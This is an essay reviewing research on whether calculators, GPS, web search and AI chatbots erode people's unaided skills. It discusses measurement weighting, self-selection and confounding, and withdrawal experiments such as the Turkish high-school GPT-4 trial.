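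Older pupils' results look more like a shift in what they practised. Among 17-year-olds, correct answers on fractions fell from 76% to 56% in the 1990s, a large drop even for a set of three questions, while correct answers on percentages rose from 67% to 70%. Thirteen-year-olds also improved on percentages, by eight points. Calculators make percentages easy, so if pupils had simply stopped practising whatever a calculator could do, their unaided scores on percentages should have fallen too. A change in what schools taught fits the pattern better. Loveless considers both the curriculum and growing calculator use plausible causes and doesn't claim to know which mattered more.

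Whether American children were getting better at mathematics depended on the skills tested. *The Arithmetic Gap*, published by the American educators' association ASCD, compares the trend test with the main NAEP, a newer test that follows the NCTM's priorities and allows calculators on over a third of its fourth-grade questions. Nine-year-olds gained 0.06 SD on the trend test between 1990 and 1999, while the gain on the main test was 0.69 SD between 1990 and 2003. The four extra years explain only part of this roughly tenfold difference.

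Unaided arithmetic seems to have declined further among university students. LeFevre, Douglas and Wylie (2017) report in *Declines in Numeracy Skill among University Students* that speed and accuracy on sums such as 34 + 17 fell by 25–40% over 20 years. In their longest comparison, Canadian students in 2010 were about half as fluent as those in the early 1990s. In Northern Ireland, average scores on a test of mathematical reasoning fell from 53% in 1992 to 41% in 2002. Psychology students there scored 46% in 2013.

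A composition effect could explain part of the declines. If universities admitted a larger share of young people over those years, the average student would have been weaker at arithmetic even if no school had changed its teaching. LeFevre and colleagues also found that the declines were correlated with when students reported they had started using a calculator. But later cohorts had also followed a new curriculum, introduced in many Canadian provinces in the late 1990s, that left less time for practising sums. The correlation is therefore not enough to separate the effect of calculator use from that of the curriculum.

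### The case for measuring the person and the tool together

All of these declines are in unaided performance, which some philosophers and psychologists think is the wrong thing to measure. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that the mind can extend beyond the head. Their example was Otto, a man with a failing memory who looks up addresses in a notebook the way other people recall them from memory. According to the summary in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a tool counts as part of someone's thinking if it is reliably available, easy to access, and automatically endorsed (trusted without checking).

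If the notebook is part of Otto's memory, taking it away before a memory test is unfair to him, just as it would be unfair to test a clerk without the calculator he has used every working day for thirty years. Clark makes the point in biological terms in Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’*: "The brain is unconcerned about where and how things get done." People have always used whatever aids were available, from notches on bone to written numerals, so the unaided brain was never a natural unit to test.

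Psychologists reached a similar position through different reasoning. Salomon and colleagues asked whether intelligence belongs to the individual or to the person and machine together. Perkins (1993) wrote mainly about effects with a technology, building on the idea that intelligence is distributed across people, symbols and artefacts. More recently, Dubova and co-authors have argued that cognitive science focuses too much on individuals and should study how social and technological systems extend their thinking.

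Loveless takes the opposite view. To him, believing that a nine-year-old can compute when she needs a calculator is like believing that she can ride a bicycle when she needs training wheels. The comparison assumes that she will one day have to do without the calculator, as she will the training wheels. Most adults never have to, because they have a phone with a calculator in reach for nearly every sum they need to do.

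So a critic of the extended mind thesis has to explain why unaided skill matters even when the tool is nearly always available. Some of the possible reasons are much stronger than others.

People can lose access to the tools they rely on. Phones run out of battery, exam halls ban them, and an AI company can raise its prices or withdraw a model. Losing access to a calculator is a minor nuisance because calculators are so cheap and simple. Access is less secure for an AI service that needs an internet connection and a subscription, and an outage could affect everyone who depends on it at once.

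Checking an answer takes skill. A nurse who types 5 instead of 0.5 when working out a dose gets an answer ten times too large, and she needs a rough idea of the right answer to notice. This is a reason to keep estimation skills and perhaps times tables, but not necessarily long division. The argument is stronger for AI, because wrong answers from a calculator nearly always come from user error, while a language model can be wrong even when the user has done everything right. Margondai and colleagues conclude that a well-used language model doesn't meet Clark and Chalmers's condition of automatic endorsement, because people should consult it and check what it produces.

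This second reason is a weaker objection to measuring assisted performance than it appears. If an assisted test includes problems that the AI sometimes gets wrong, people who can't check its answers will lose marks. The test would miss this weakness only if researchers chose problems that the AI always gets right.

**Later skills build on earlier ones.** LeFevre and colleagues make this argument most fully. A student who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 can concentrate on the algebra instead of using up working memory on the multiplication and losing her place. They compare this to reading, where someone who struggles with individual words won't follow the paragraph. In one of their studies, students answered simple divisions such as 48 ÷ 6 from memory only about 40% of the time. Otherwise they subtracted repeatedly, worked from a fact they knew, or guessed.

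The direct evidence for this is weaker than the argument. *The Hierarchical Relations Among Mathematical Competencies* tested 236 undergraduates and found that addition and subtraction predicted multiplication and division, which predicted fractions, which predicted algebra. We would expect this pattern if each skill depended on the one before. But people who are good at one kind of mathematics tend to be good at the others anyway, so the study doesn't show that a student who forgot her times tables would get worse at algebra.

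*Automaticity in Computation and Student Success in Introductory Physical Science Courses* (2016) links the weaker emphasis on computation in American schools to a fall in the share of bachelor's degrees awarded in physics (down 25% between 1984 and 2011) and chemistry (down 33%). The dates don't fit very well, because the state standards that reduced this emphasis came in between 1990 and 2010. A child who was eight in 1990 would have graduated from college in about 2004, so the new standards can't explain a fall in the 1980s or much of one in the 1990s. The share can also fall because more students choose business or nursing.

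Hembree's results count somewhat against the argument, since average pupils with calculators improved at both computation and problem solving on paper. But those pupils still had traditional arithmetic lessons, so a defender of the argument could accept the findings and say that the trouble starts when schools drop the lessons.

### How far calculators are a guide to AI

Margondai and colleagues treat the calculator research as evidence against expecting harm from AI, though they acknowledge that AI may be different. It seems fairer to treat it as evidence about one way of using AI, where pupils use a chatbot in some lessons but still learn to write and reason for themselves. It is much weaker evidence about a school that stops teaching essay writing.

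AI may also displace more skills than calculators did. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance*, point out that it can produce ideas and arguments, covers a broad range of skills, and keeps changing, so nobody can say in advance which skills it will affect. This weakens the argument that a decline in one skill reflects effort moving to another. When calculators took over long division, pupils could spend the time on problem solving, which calculators couldn't do. A pupil who stops drafting essays to concentrate on planning them may end up using the chatbot for planning too.

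The argument about later skills becomes less certain for the same reason. Preparing for algebra is a reason to learn times tables only if people still need to do algebra unaided. If AI takes over algebra and most of what people use algebra for, there must be another reason to learn them, such as checking the AI's work or the value of understanding mathematics for its own sake.

### When unaided scores fall and assisted scores rise

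Suppose a country tests its adults in 2025 and 2035, both with AI and without. Unaided scores fall by 0.2 SD and assisted scores rise by 0.5 SD. To combine the two, someone has to choose a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for unaided performance, with the rest going to assisted performance:

overall change = *w* × (−0.2) + (1 − *w*) × 0.5 = 0.5 − 0.7*w*

| Weight on unaided performance | Overall change, in SD |
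|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.43 |
| 0.5 | +0.15 |
| 0.71 | about 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.13 |

The country's overall performance has improved unless unaided performance gets more than about 71% of the weight. That seems at first to favour the tool, since people rarely have to work without one. If they lack AI for 5% of their tasks and every task matters equally, *w* is 0.05 and the overall change is +0.47 SD.

But the tasks people face without AI may matter more, as when a doctor loses access to it during an emergency. If each unaided task matters 20 times as much as an assisted one, *w* rises to 0.51 and the overall gain shrinks to 0.14 SD. The gain disappears only when the ratio reaches nearly 48. That may sound extreme for an office worker, but less so for an airline pilot. The right weight for a child is different, because the skills she has at ten affect what she can learn at fifteen.

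Whether the combined score rises or falls can also depend on whether changes are measured in standard deviations (SD) or in marks. AI often helps weak performers more than strong ones, which would bunch the assisted scores together and make their SD smaller. Suppose the test has 100 marks, with an SD of 20 marks unaided and 6 marks assisted. The unaided fall of 0.2 SD is then 4 marks, and the assisted rise of 0.5 SD is only 3. With equal weights, the country's combined score rises by 0.15 if measured in SD but falls by half a mark if measured in marks.

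Assisted scores can rise without people improving. If the AI of 2035 is better than the AI of 2025, scores could rise even if users only copied its answers. That would be a real gain for anyone who needed the work done, but it wouldn't show how much the users contributed. When nine-year-olds' scores with calculators improved in the 1990s, Loveless thinks the most likely reason was that the children had become more familiar with the device, which would be a change in the children rather than in the tool.

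Reporting scores both with and without the tool would settle some arguments. It would show whether people had lost an unaided skill, and whether their results with the tool made up for the loss on the tasks tested. It would also prevent anyone from presenting the nine-year-olds' 57% or their 85% as the complete result. A tracking study can collect both scores fairly cheaply by testing people with and without AI.

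Measurement can't determine how much weight each ability deserves. That depends on how often people will be without the tool, what happens when they are, and how much they value being able to do something themselves. A reader of the Transformer article on Clark complained that losing expertise is what a normal person would call "making us stupid", however well people do with a chatbot. Clark could accept the facts in that complaint and still disagree with it. People also still disagree about how much arithmetic skill matters now that they have calculators. CTV News' *Why Canadian students are falling behind in math* reports that the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, wants every child to take a compulsory times-tables check by the end of Grade 4.

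## GPS and surveys of AI users: does the tool change people, or do different people use it?

The easiest way to study whether a tool has reduced people's unaided skill is to ask them how much they use it, give them a test, and see whether heavy users do worse. Many studies of satellite navigation (GPS) and the best-known surveys of AI users work this way. But people choose how much to use a tool, and their reasons for using it may also affect their test scores.

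If drivers who use GPS every day are worse than other drivers at finding their way without it, GPS may have weakened their navigation by depriving them of practice. But their poor navigation may have led them to use GPS, since people who have always got lost easily have more reason to use it. This is called reverse causation. A third factor, called a confounder, could also cause both the poor navigation and the GPS use. For example, people who feel anxious in unfamiliar places might explore less, and so learn less about finding their way, and might also want a voice telling them where to turn. Both problems arise from self-selection, which means that people choose for themselves whether to use GPS.

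All of these explanations predict the same negative correlation between GPS use and navigation ability. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two measurements are unrelated.) Several of the explanations can be true at once. *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a possible loop in which people who lack confidence in their navigation rely on GPS, get less practice, and so rely on it more.

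### Fifty drivers in Montreal

In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove at least four days a week in Montreal. They estimated each driver's lifetime hours of GPS use by asking about past use, then had everyone find objects in two virtual mazes without GPS.

In one maze, twelve paths led out from a central platform, with landmarks such as pyramids in the distance. Participants saw the paths in neighbouring pairs and learned which path in each pair held an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently. Someone who had learned that an object lay a little to the right of the pyramids could still find it, but someone who had learned to take the left path on seeing the pyramids would often go wrong. The first strategy uses spatial memory, and the second resembles following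 a GPS instruction.

Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did slightly worse on the first trial with the new pairs (a correlation of −0.22). In the other maze, they noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26) and drew poorer maps afterwards (−0.22). These correlations are weak. For example, GPS hours account for about 5% of the variation in the quality of the drivers' maps.

With only 50 people, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.14 in either direction. Dahmani and Bohbot used one-tailed intervals, which test for an effect only in the expected direction. The usual two-tailed test requires a correlation of about 0.28, and none of the correlations for lifetime hours reached that. But nine of the 33 correlations between GPS habits and maze performance met their one-tailed standard, when chance would produce one or two. That favours a real relationship, although the measures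 overlap, so one unusual sample could produce several of these results.

About three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot invited everyone back for an unplanned follow-up. Many participants had moved away, and only 13 returned. Those who had used GPS for more hours in the meantime declined more on the second trial with the new pairs (−0.68) and in map drawing (−0.52).

Unlike the first part, the follow-up compares people with their own earlier scores, which removes the effect of anything that stays the same about them, such as a lifelong tendency to get lost. But only 13 people returned. With so few people, and after adjusting for two earlier measurements, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.3, so these correlations are much weaker evidence than they would be with 500 people. Results from the same maze were also inconsistent. GPS hours had almost no relationship with the change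 on the first trial (0.05), and only a weak one with the change on both trials combined (−0.15).

A follow-up also doesn't remove confounders that change over time. A new parent who is short of sleep might both use GPS more and remember less. Dahmani and Bohbot caution against drawing strong conclusions from so few people.

They nevertheless argue that GPS probably caused the decline, because people who used it more did not rate their own sense of direction as worse (the correlation with lifetime GPS hours was only 0.07 in the full sample). But self-ratings were a poor guide to ability in this group. They had no significant relationship with performance in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves higher tended to do worse on the second trial with the new pairs (correlation −0.28). A driver could therefore use GPS because she navigates badly and still think her sense of direction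 is fine.

In the follow-up, the interval for the correlation between GPS hours and the change in self-ratings ran from −0.92 to 0.98, which is consistent with almost any relationship. A better check for reverse causation would be to test whether the people who did worst in the mazes at the start later used GPS most.

How researchers ask about GPS also affects the results. In Dahmani and Bohbot's study, scores on a questionnaire about feeling dependent on GPS had a correlation of −0.58 with self-rated sense of direction, while hours of GPS use had almost no correlation with it. Part of the first correlation is built into the questionnaire, because it includes a statement about getting lost easily without GPS, and anyone who agrees with that is describing herself as a poor navigator.

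Topete and colleagues found much the same with a different questionnaire. Among 249 students, dependence on GPS correlated at −0.56 with self-rated sense of direction. Among the 61 who also learned their way around a virtual campus, dependence correlated at −0.34 with tested navigation. Reported use of turn-by-turn directions correlated at only −0.23 with tested navigation, which was not significant. If lack of practice were the main cause, we would expect use to correlate with navigation at least as strongly as a feeling of dependence does, though the measure of use was fairly crude.

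### When researchers choose who uses GPS

Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies and pooled the results of 18. GPS use had a correlation of −0.18 with knowledge of an environment, which researchers test by asking people to point towards landmarks or draw a map, and −0.25 with self-rated sense of direction. Its correlation with wayfinding, or getting to a place, was 0.07, with a margin of error from −0.28 to 0.41. Miola's team rated about 69% of the studies as having a moderate or high risk of bias.

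The wayfinding result is weak evidence about lost skill, because most of the experiments tested people while they were using GPS. The results for environmental knowledge are more useful, especially if we separate the experiments from the other studies.

In six experiments, the researchers decided who would use GPS while learning an environment. GPS users learned less in two experiments, did better on at least one measure in two, and did no differently in two. The other five studies compared people by how much they chose to use GPS or look at a similar map, and in all five, heavier use went with poorer knowledge. This pattern would appear if people who are worse at learning environments choose to use GPS more.

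Harm that takes years to develop could also explain this pattern, because most of the experiments were too short to detect it. One of the two experiments that favoured GPS let people keep using it during the test, so it is poor evidence that they had learned more. In the longest experiment, people used GPS in augmented-reality glasses for about three hours a week over three months. It found no significant effect on wayfinding afterwards, but forty hours of use is little compared with a decade of driving, and Miola and colleagues rated the experiment's risk of bias as high.

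Some evidence points to long-term harm. Topete and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Ishikawa in which people who had used in-car navigation more over the years found their way less efficiently, even after he controlled for their self-rated sense of direction and their ability to rotate shapes mentally. But the navigation test had only three trials, so a single wrong turn could change someone's score a lot.

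People's confidence in their sense of direction may influence whether they use GPS more than their navigation ability does. In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, healthy older adults who relied more on GPS rated their sense of direction lower, but did no worse on tests of navigation. Many of them had learned to find their way long before GPS was common, so this result is weaker evidence that GPS does no harm to the navigation ability of people who have used it since they began to drive.

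### Testing navigation with a mobile game

Small samples are a recurring problem in this research, and a game called *Sea Hero Quest* has greatly reduced it. Players see a map with several checkpoints and then steer a boat to them (Spiers, Coutrot and Hornberger, 2022, *How the environment shapes our ability to navigate*). The app records each player's route, and a shorter route means better navigation. More than 4.3 million people played it between 2016 and 2019, according to *Cultural determinants of the gap between self-estimated navigation ability and wayfinding performance*. The main finding of *Virtual navigation tested on a mobile app is predictive of real-world wayfinding* is that scores also predict how well people find their way in real streets.

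Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, used the game to test 817 American adults whom they had recruited and paid. They also gave them Dahmani and Bohbot's seven-question scale of how often people rely on GPS, and left one question out of the analysis because they did not think it measured reliance. Overall, people who relied on GPS more did not navigate significantly worse. (One analysis suggested that the relationship differed between men and women, but the difference was tiny.)

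Dahmani and Bohbot had found some correlations of about −0.25 with the same questionnaire. A true correlation of that size would have been very hard to miss in a sample of 817, where chance typically produces a correlation of only about 0.035. However, the game involves memorising a map, while the mazes involve learning places by exploring, and GPS might weaken only the second ability. Even so, the result is difficult to reconcile with a large general loss of navigation ability.

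In the same study, people who played more video games navigated better. This correlation calls for the same doubt as the GPS correlations and doesn't prove that games help, because people who find navigation easy may enjoy games more. Yavuz and colleagues therefore call for experiments to test whether gaming improves navigation.

Self-selection remains a problem even with millions of players, because adding volunteers makes an average more precise but not more representative. Coutrot, Kievit and colleagues (2025), in *Education Is Positively and Causally Linked With Spatial Navigation Ability*, analysed 397,162 players but left out everyone over 70. Players of that age were much better navigators than we would expect of their age group, presumably because older people who were frail or confused seldom downloaded a navigation game.

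To test whether education improves navigation, Coutrot and colleagues used a change in the law that affected how long some players stayed at school. In 1972 the United Kingdom raised the minimum school-leaving age from 15 to 16, starting with people born in 1957. People born just before and just after the start of 1957 should otherwise be much alike. Navigation scores were slightly higher from the 1957 cohort onwards, by the equivalent of about 0.8 IQ points. More capable teenagers choosing to stay at school can't explain this difference, because the law changed for everyone at once. GPS had no equivalent starting date, since drivers adopted it gradually and for their own reasons.

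### Web search and memory

Randomly assigning people to conditions removes self-selection but doesn't guarantee a reliable result. In 2011, Betsy Sparrow and colleagues reported that people remember less of what they expect to be able to look up later, a finding journalists called the Google effect. In one experiment, people typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who thought the computer would save the statements recalled fewer of them than those who thought it would erase them.

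Margondai and colleagues point out that parts of this research have repeatedly failed to replicate. One failure came in the Social Sciences Replication Project, which repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* and published its results in 2018. The project repeated the 2011 paper's experiment on whether hard trivia questions make people think of computers, not the one on saved statements. This failure to replicate therefore weakens confidence in the paper as a whole but doesn't directly refute the result about saved statements, which agrees with other experiments on material that people can store.

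Even a reliable Google effect would be a modest finding. Someone who doesn't memorise a phone number because it is in her phone could still memorise it if she had to. The experiment tested what people retained under particular conditions, not whether years of web searches reduce their capacity to remember.

### Why technology users might have healthier minds

Many studies link technology use with better cognition. In 2025, Jared Benge and Michael Scullin reviewed 136 papers on adults over 50 and pooled the results of 57. The journal column *Pandora's box* reports that the studies covered 411,430 people. Those who used digital technology had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment.

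This result could arise because healthier people use more technology. Someone whose memory is failing may find a new phone hard to learn, forget her passwords and give up. *The Critical Moderating Role of Cognitive Function in Digital Inclusion* describes research from CREATE, an American centre that studies ageing and technology, in which older people's processing speed and working memory predicted whether they adopted technology and used it successfully.

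Suppose smartphones have no effect on cognition, and 200 of 1,000 older people are cognitively impaired. Half of those 200 use a smartphone, compared with 70% of the other 800.

| | Impaired | Not impaired | Share impaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone users | 100 | 560 | 15% |
| Non-users | 100 | 240 | 29% |

The odds of impairment are 100 to 560 among users and 100 to 240 among non-users, so they are 57% lower among users. A fairly ordinary difference in who uses a phone can produce almost exactly the figure Benge and Scullin found.

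Two of their findings make it less likely that selection alone explains the association. It remained after adjustment for demographic, social, economic and health factors, and for cognitive reserve, the resilience to brain disease that people are thought to build up through education and mental activity. Technology users also declined more slowly over time. Measuring technology use before the decline is an improvement on a single survey. But dementia usually develops for years before a diagnosis. Someone whose thinking has begun to slow may avoid new devices long before a doctor notices anything, and researchers can't adjust for that undetected decline.

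Self-selection could even hide a serious harm. Users could have 58% lower odds of impairment than non-users even if technology doubled their odds, provided that self-selection alone would have made those odds 79% lower. In the smartphone example, selection would be that strong if only a third of impaired people used a phone, rather than half. There is no evidence that technology doubles the odds, but this possibility is a reason not to treat the 58% as a measure of benefit.

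Income and education pose the same problem. Žnidarič and colleagues, who deliberately collected evidence of harm, note that socioeconomic circumstances often drive both technology use and cognitive outcomes. These circumstances can therefore distort the findings of both a large study that finds benefits and a large review of harms.

Benge and Scullin's participants had also finished school long before they could have used a chatbot. Even if computers did protect them from dementia, this wouldn't show whether a teenager who drafts every essay with AI learns to write.

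### What the surveys of AI users measured

Michael Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom and found that those who used AI tools more had lower critical-thinking scores, with a correlation of −0.68. Cognitive offloading statistically accounted for much of this relationship, because heavier users reported more offloading and people who offloaded more scored lower. Margondai and colleagues' summary of the study says the effect was strongest among the youngest users.

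The correlations may mean that AI use leads to offloading, which weakens critical thinking. They could also arise because people who dislike demanding thought offload more and choose AI tools for that purpose. A survey taken on one occasion can't show whether the AI use or the thinking habits came first.

Participants reported their own AI use and offloading, and the measure of critical thinking also relied at least partly on their descriptions of their own thinking. Someone who readily admits to relying on AI may also admit to not checking her sources, while a more self-assured person may deny both. Higher reported AI use would then go with lower critical thinking scores even if the two people reasoned equally well.

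The GPS research suggests how much this could matter. In Topete and colleagues' data, dependence on GPS correlated much more strongly with how well people thought they navigated (−0.56) than with how well they did on a test (−0.34). Gerlich's −0.68 is nearly four times the pooled correlation between GPS use and knowledge of an environment. AI may have a larger effect than GPS, but the similarity of the questions is at least as likely to explain such a strong correlation.

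Critics have mostly focused on these design limits. Margondai and colleagues place Gerlich's survey among early results that are small or correlational, and Žnidarič and colleagues find the same weaknesses throughout the early research on AI. Neither criticism shows that Gerlich's conclusion is false. A survey of this kind would probably find a negative correlation if AI weakens critical thinking, but it could easily find one even if AI has no such effect.

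Lee and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in their jobs. The workers reported doing less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more critical thinking when they had more confidence in themselves.

The workers in this study reported whether they had thought critically during a task and how much effort it had taken. They did not take a test of critical thinking, and there was no comparison group of non-users. Lee and colleagues acknowledged that some participants confused putting less effort into a task with thinking less critically about it. For example, someone who finishes a report in half the time may feel that she has thought less, even if she checked every important claim.

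The difficulty of the task could also explain the result. A worker who asks a chatbot to alphabetize a list has good reason to trust it and little to think about, but she has less reason to trust it with interpreting a contract, and much more to check. Her confidence would then be lower on the tasks that required more critical thinking, even if confidence had no effect on how carefully she thought.

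The survey is still useful evidence about habits. If people often accept AI's work without checking it, they get less practice at checking, and the argument from practice predicts that they will get worse at it. Lee and colleagues studied only the first step, not whether the workers' unaided skill later declined.

### How a modest confounder creates or hides an effect

Suppose a survey includes 100 younger and 100 older adults. The younger group averages 95 on a critical thinking test and the older group 105. AI use has no effect on anyone's score, but 60% of the younger adults and 20% of the older adults are heavy users.

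The heavy users are therefore 60 people who average 95 and 20 who average 105, for an overall average of 97.5. The light users average 101.7. The gap of about four points is due to the heavy users being younger, though it looks like a loss of ability.

A confounder can also hide harm. Suppose instead that the survey includes 100 graduates, who would average 105 without AI, and 100 non-graduates, who would average 95. Heavy users make up 60% of the graduates and 20% of the non-graduates, and heavy use lowers each user's score by four points.

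| What is happening | Heavy users' average | Light users' average | Apparent effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people use AI more and score lower | 97.5 | 101.7 | −4.2 | 0 |
| Graduates use AI more and score higher | 98.5 | 98.3 | +0.2 | −4 |

In the second case, the comparison doesn't show the damage because the people affected had higher scores to begin with, as the PISA pupils in Thailand who drafted with AI may have.

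The same calculation works for correlations. With everything measured in standard deviations,

observed correlation = effect of use + (correlation of confounder with use × effect of confounder on score)

Topete and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between dependence on GPS and anxiety about navigation. If each additional standard deviation of anxiety lowered navigation scores by 0.42 standard deviations, and GPS had no effect on those scores, GPS dependence and navigation scores would still have a correlation of 0.43 × −0.42, or −0.18. This is the same as the pooled correlation between GPS use and environmental knowledge.

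Both links would have to exceed 0.8 in strength to produce Gerlich's correlation of −0.68, or one would have to be even stronger to make up for a weaker one. No modest confounder could do that alone, but age, education and overlapping self-ratings might do it together, or they might exaggerate a smaller real effect.

Researchers usually try to remove confounders by measuring them and adjusting for them statistically, but the adjustment is only as good as the measurements. Suppose that only 60% of the variation in scores on an anxiety questionnaire reflects real differences in anxiety, and the rest is noise. Adjusting for those scores would shrink the false correlation of −0.18 only to about −0.08. In a survey of 5,000 people, that correlation would still be highly statistically significant, and the researchers could sincerely report that GPS use predicted worse navigation even after controlling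 for anxiety.

Testing people before they start using AI does more to separate the tool's effects from existing differences between users and non-users, particularly if researchers analyse the data as they would a randomised trial (target trial emulation). But only random assignment also balances confounders that nobody measured.

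## Experiments that give people AI and then take it away

Nobody can randomly assign half a country to use AI for ten years, but researchers can assign half a class to use it for an hour. In a withdrawal experiment, one group practises a task with AI while another practises without it. The researchers then take the AI away and give everyone the same unaided test. The effect is the difference between the groups:

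effect of AI access = average unaided score after practice with AI − average unaided score after practice without it

The measured effect of AI can be negative even when everyone improves. If people who practise with AI improve from 40 marks to 50, and people who practise without it improve from 40 to 60, the effect is −10 marks. Most of these experiments teach people something new, so a negative effect usually means that the people who practised with AI learned less than the others.

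The formula gives the effect of offering AI to everyone in the group, including those who ignore the offer. If two-thirds accept and the group's average rises by 0.2 SD, the users gained 0.3 SD on average, provided that the offer had no effect on the rest.

Participants in a randomised trial also choose how to use the AI, and some students ask for answers while others ask for explanations. Comparing these groups has the same self-selection problem as surveys of GPS users. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) therefore classifies studies by whether researchers randomised the condition of interest or only observed people's usage afterwards.

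People in these experiments practise for between about ten minutes and two weeks, and the test usually covers the material they practised. The results therefore concern particular skills and knowledge, and are very weak evidence about basic abilities such as working memory or about the effects of years of daily use.

### When AI does the practice

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat a closed-book exam with problems very similar to the practice ones. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

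Each class practised in one of three ways. Some had only their books and notes. Others also had GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time, in an ordinary chat window. The rest had a guarded tutor, which was GPT-4 with the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints rather than answers.

| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
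|---|---|---|
| Books only | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guarded tutor | 65% | 32% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by half but lowered exam scores by about a sixth, or 0.19 SD, with a margin of error from roughly 0.04 to 0.35. The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores almost unchanged. A teacher could not have told from the practice scores alone which pupils were learning. The pupils also misjudged the effects. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam.

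Bastani and colleagues argue that pupils used the plain chatbot as a crutch. The pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?" But the chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time, so it may also have taught them mistakes. To separate these explanations, the researchers checked whether pupils did especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot tended to get wrong. Taken at face value, their estimates imply that the chatbot's errors caused about a third of the loss. The estimate of the remaining loss, on problems the chatbot always got right, is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

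We can't tell from the guarded tutor whether the plain chatbot hurt learning because pupils used it as a crutch or because it taught them errors. Unlike the plain chatbot, the tutor both withheld answers and had the correct ones. The crutch explanation still seems more likely, but a trial with a plain chatbot that made no mistakes would test it better. Errors could not then explain the harm, and pupils would be more tempted to copy.

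Experienced adults can learn less with AI too. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. According to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%.

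That is a difference of 0.74 SD, although with 26 people in each group the true figure could be from about 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster. The widest gap was on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code. Programmers without AI got more practice at this because they ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone.

In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, a problem that also threatens online surveys. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked recordings of people's screens. If a quarter of a control group secretly uses AI and is affected in the same way as the people given AI, the experiment will show only three-quarters of the true effect, whether that effect is good or bad.

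### Giving up sooner

People who have just lost a helpful tool might do worse because they have learned less or because they are less willing to try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three online experiments that tried to measure both effects. American adults worked on a series of problems, and half of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems on their own. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

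| Task | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Effect on solving, in SD | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people in the AI group could pass by copying answers. As a result, they dropped 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. They noticed this and added a short unaided pretest to the second experiment. It removed similar shares of both groups, and the effect fell by more than half.

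The second experiment therefore gives the best estimate of the effect on fractions. It also weakens the claim about persistence, because the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) was not statistically significant. The reading experiment did find a significant difference, though in a much smaller sample.

Ten minutes with a chatbot can't have erased the fractions these adults learned at school. More plausibly, the control group had warmed up. One of the three test problems was identical to a practice problem, which people without AI had worked through themselves a few minutes earlier. People in the AI group may also have tried less hard. Their pay didn't depend on their answers, and Liu and colleagues suggest that ordinary work feels slower than it should after a run of instant solutions.

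Either explanation would produce a real drop in unaided performance, but it might disappear after a short break or a few more problems. The researchers tested people immediately after taking the AI away and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

People in the second experiment also reported how they had used the AI. The 61% who mainly wanted answers later solved 65% of the test problems, while the 27% who wanted hints or clarification solved 76%. This difference may reflect who chose to ask for hints rather than any benefit of the hints themselves. The 12% who said they had not used the AI solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group, even though both had practised without AI, probably because confident solvers chose not to use it. If self-selection can create that 12-point gap, it could also explain the 11-point gap between people who wanted hints and people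 who wanted answers. All these groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but its three easy problems couldn't have separated good solvers from very good ones.

### Tests after a week and after 45 days

For education, the effect after some weeks matters more than the effect after five minutes. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) randomly assigned 120 business students at a Brazilian university to study a topic in artificial intelligence with or without ChatGPT. They had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation. About 45 days later, the students took a surprise, supervised test of 20 multiple-choice questions. Those who had used ChatGPT got 57.5% right and the others got 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 SD (margin of error 0.24 to 1.12).

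Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, but nearly equal numbers dropped out of each group. Barcaui didn't check whether the control group had stayed away from AI. If some of them did use it, that would probably have made the gap between the groups smaller, so it isn't a reason to doubt the harm.

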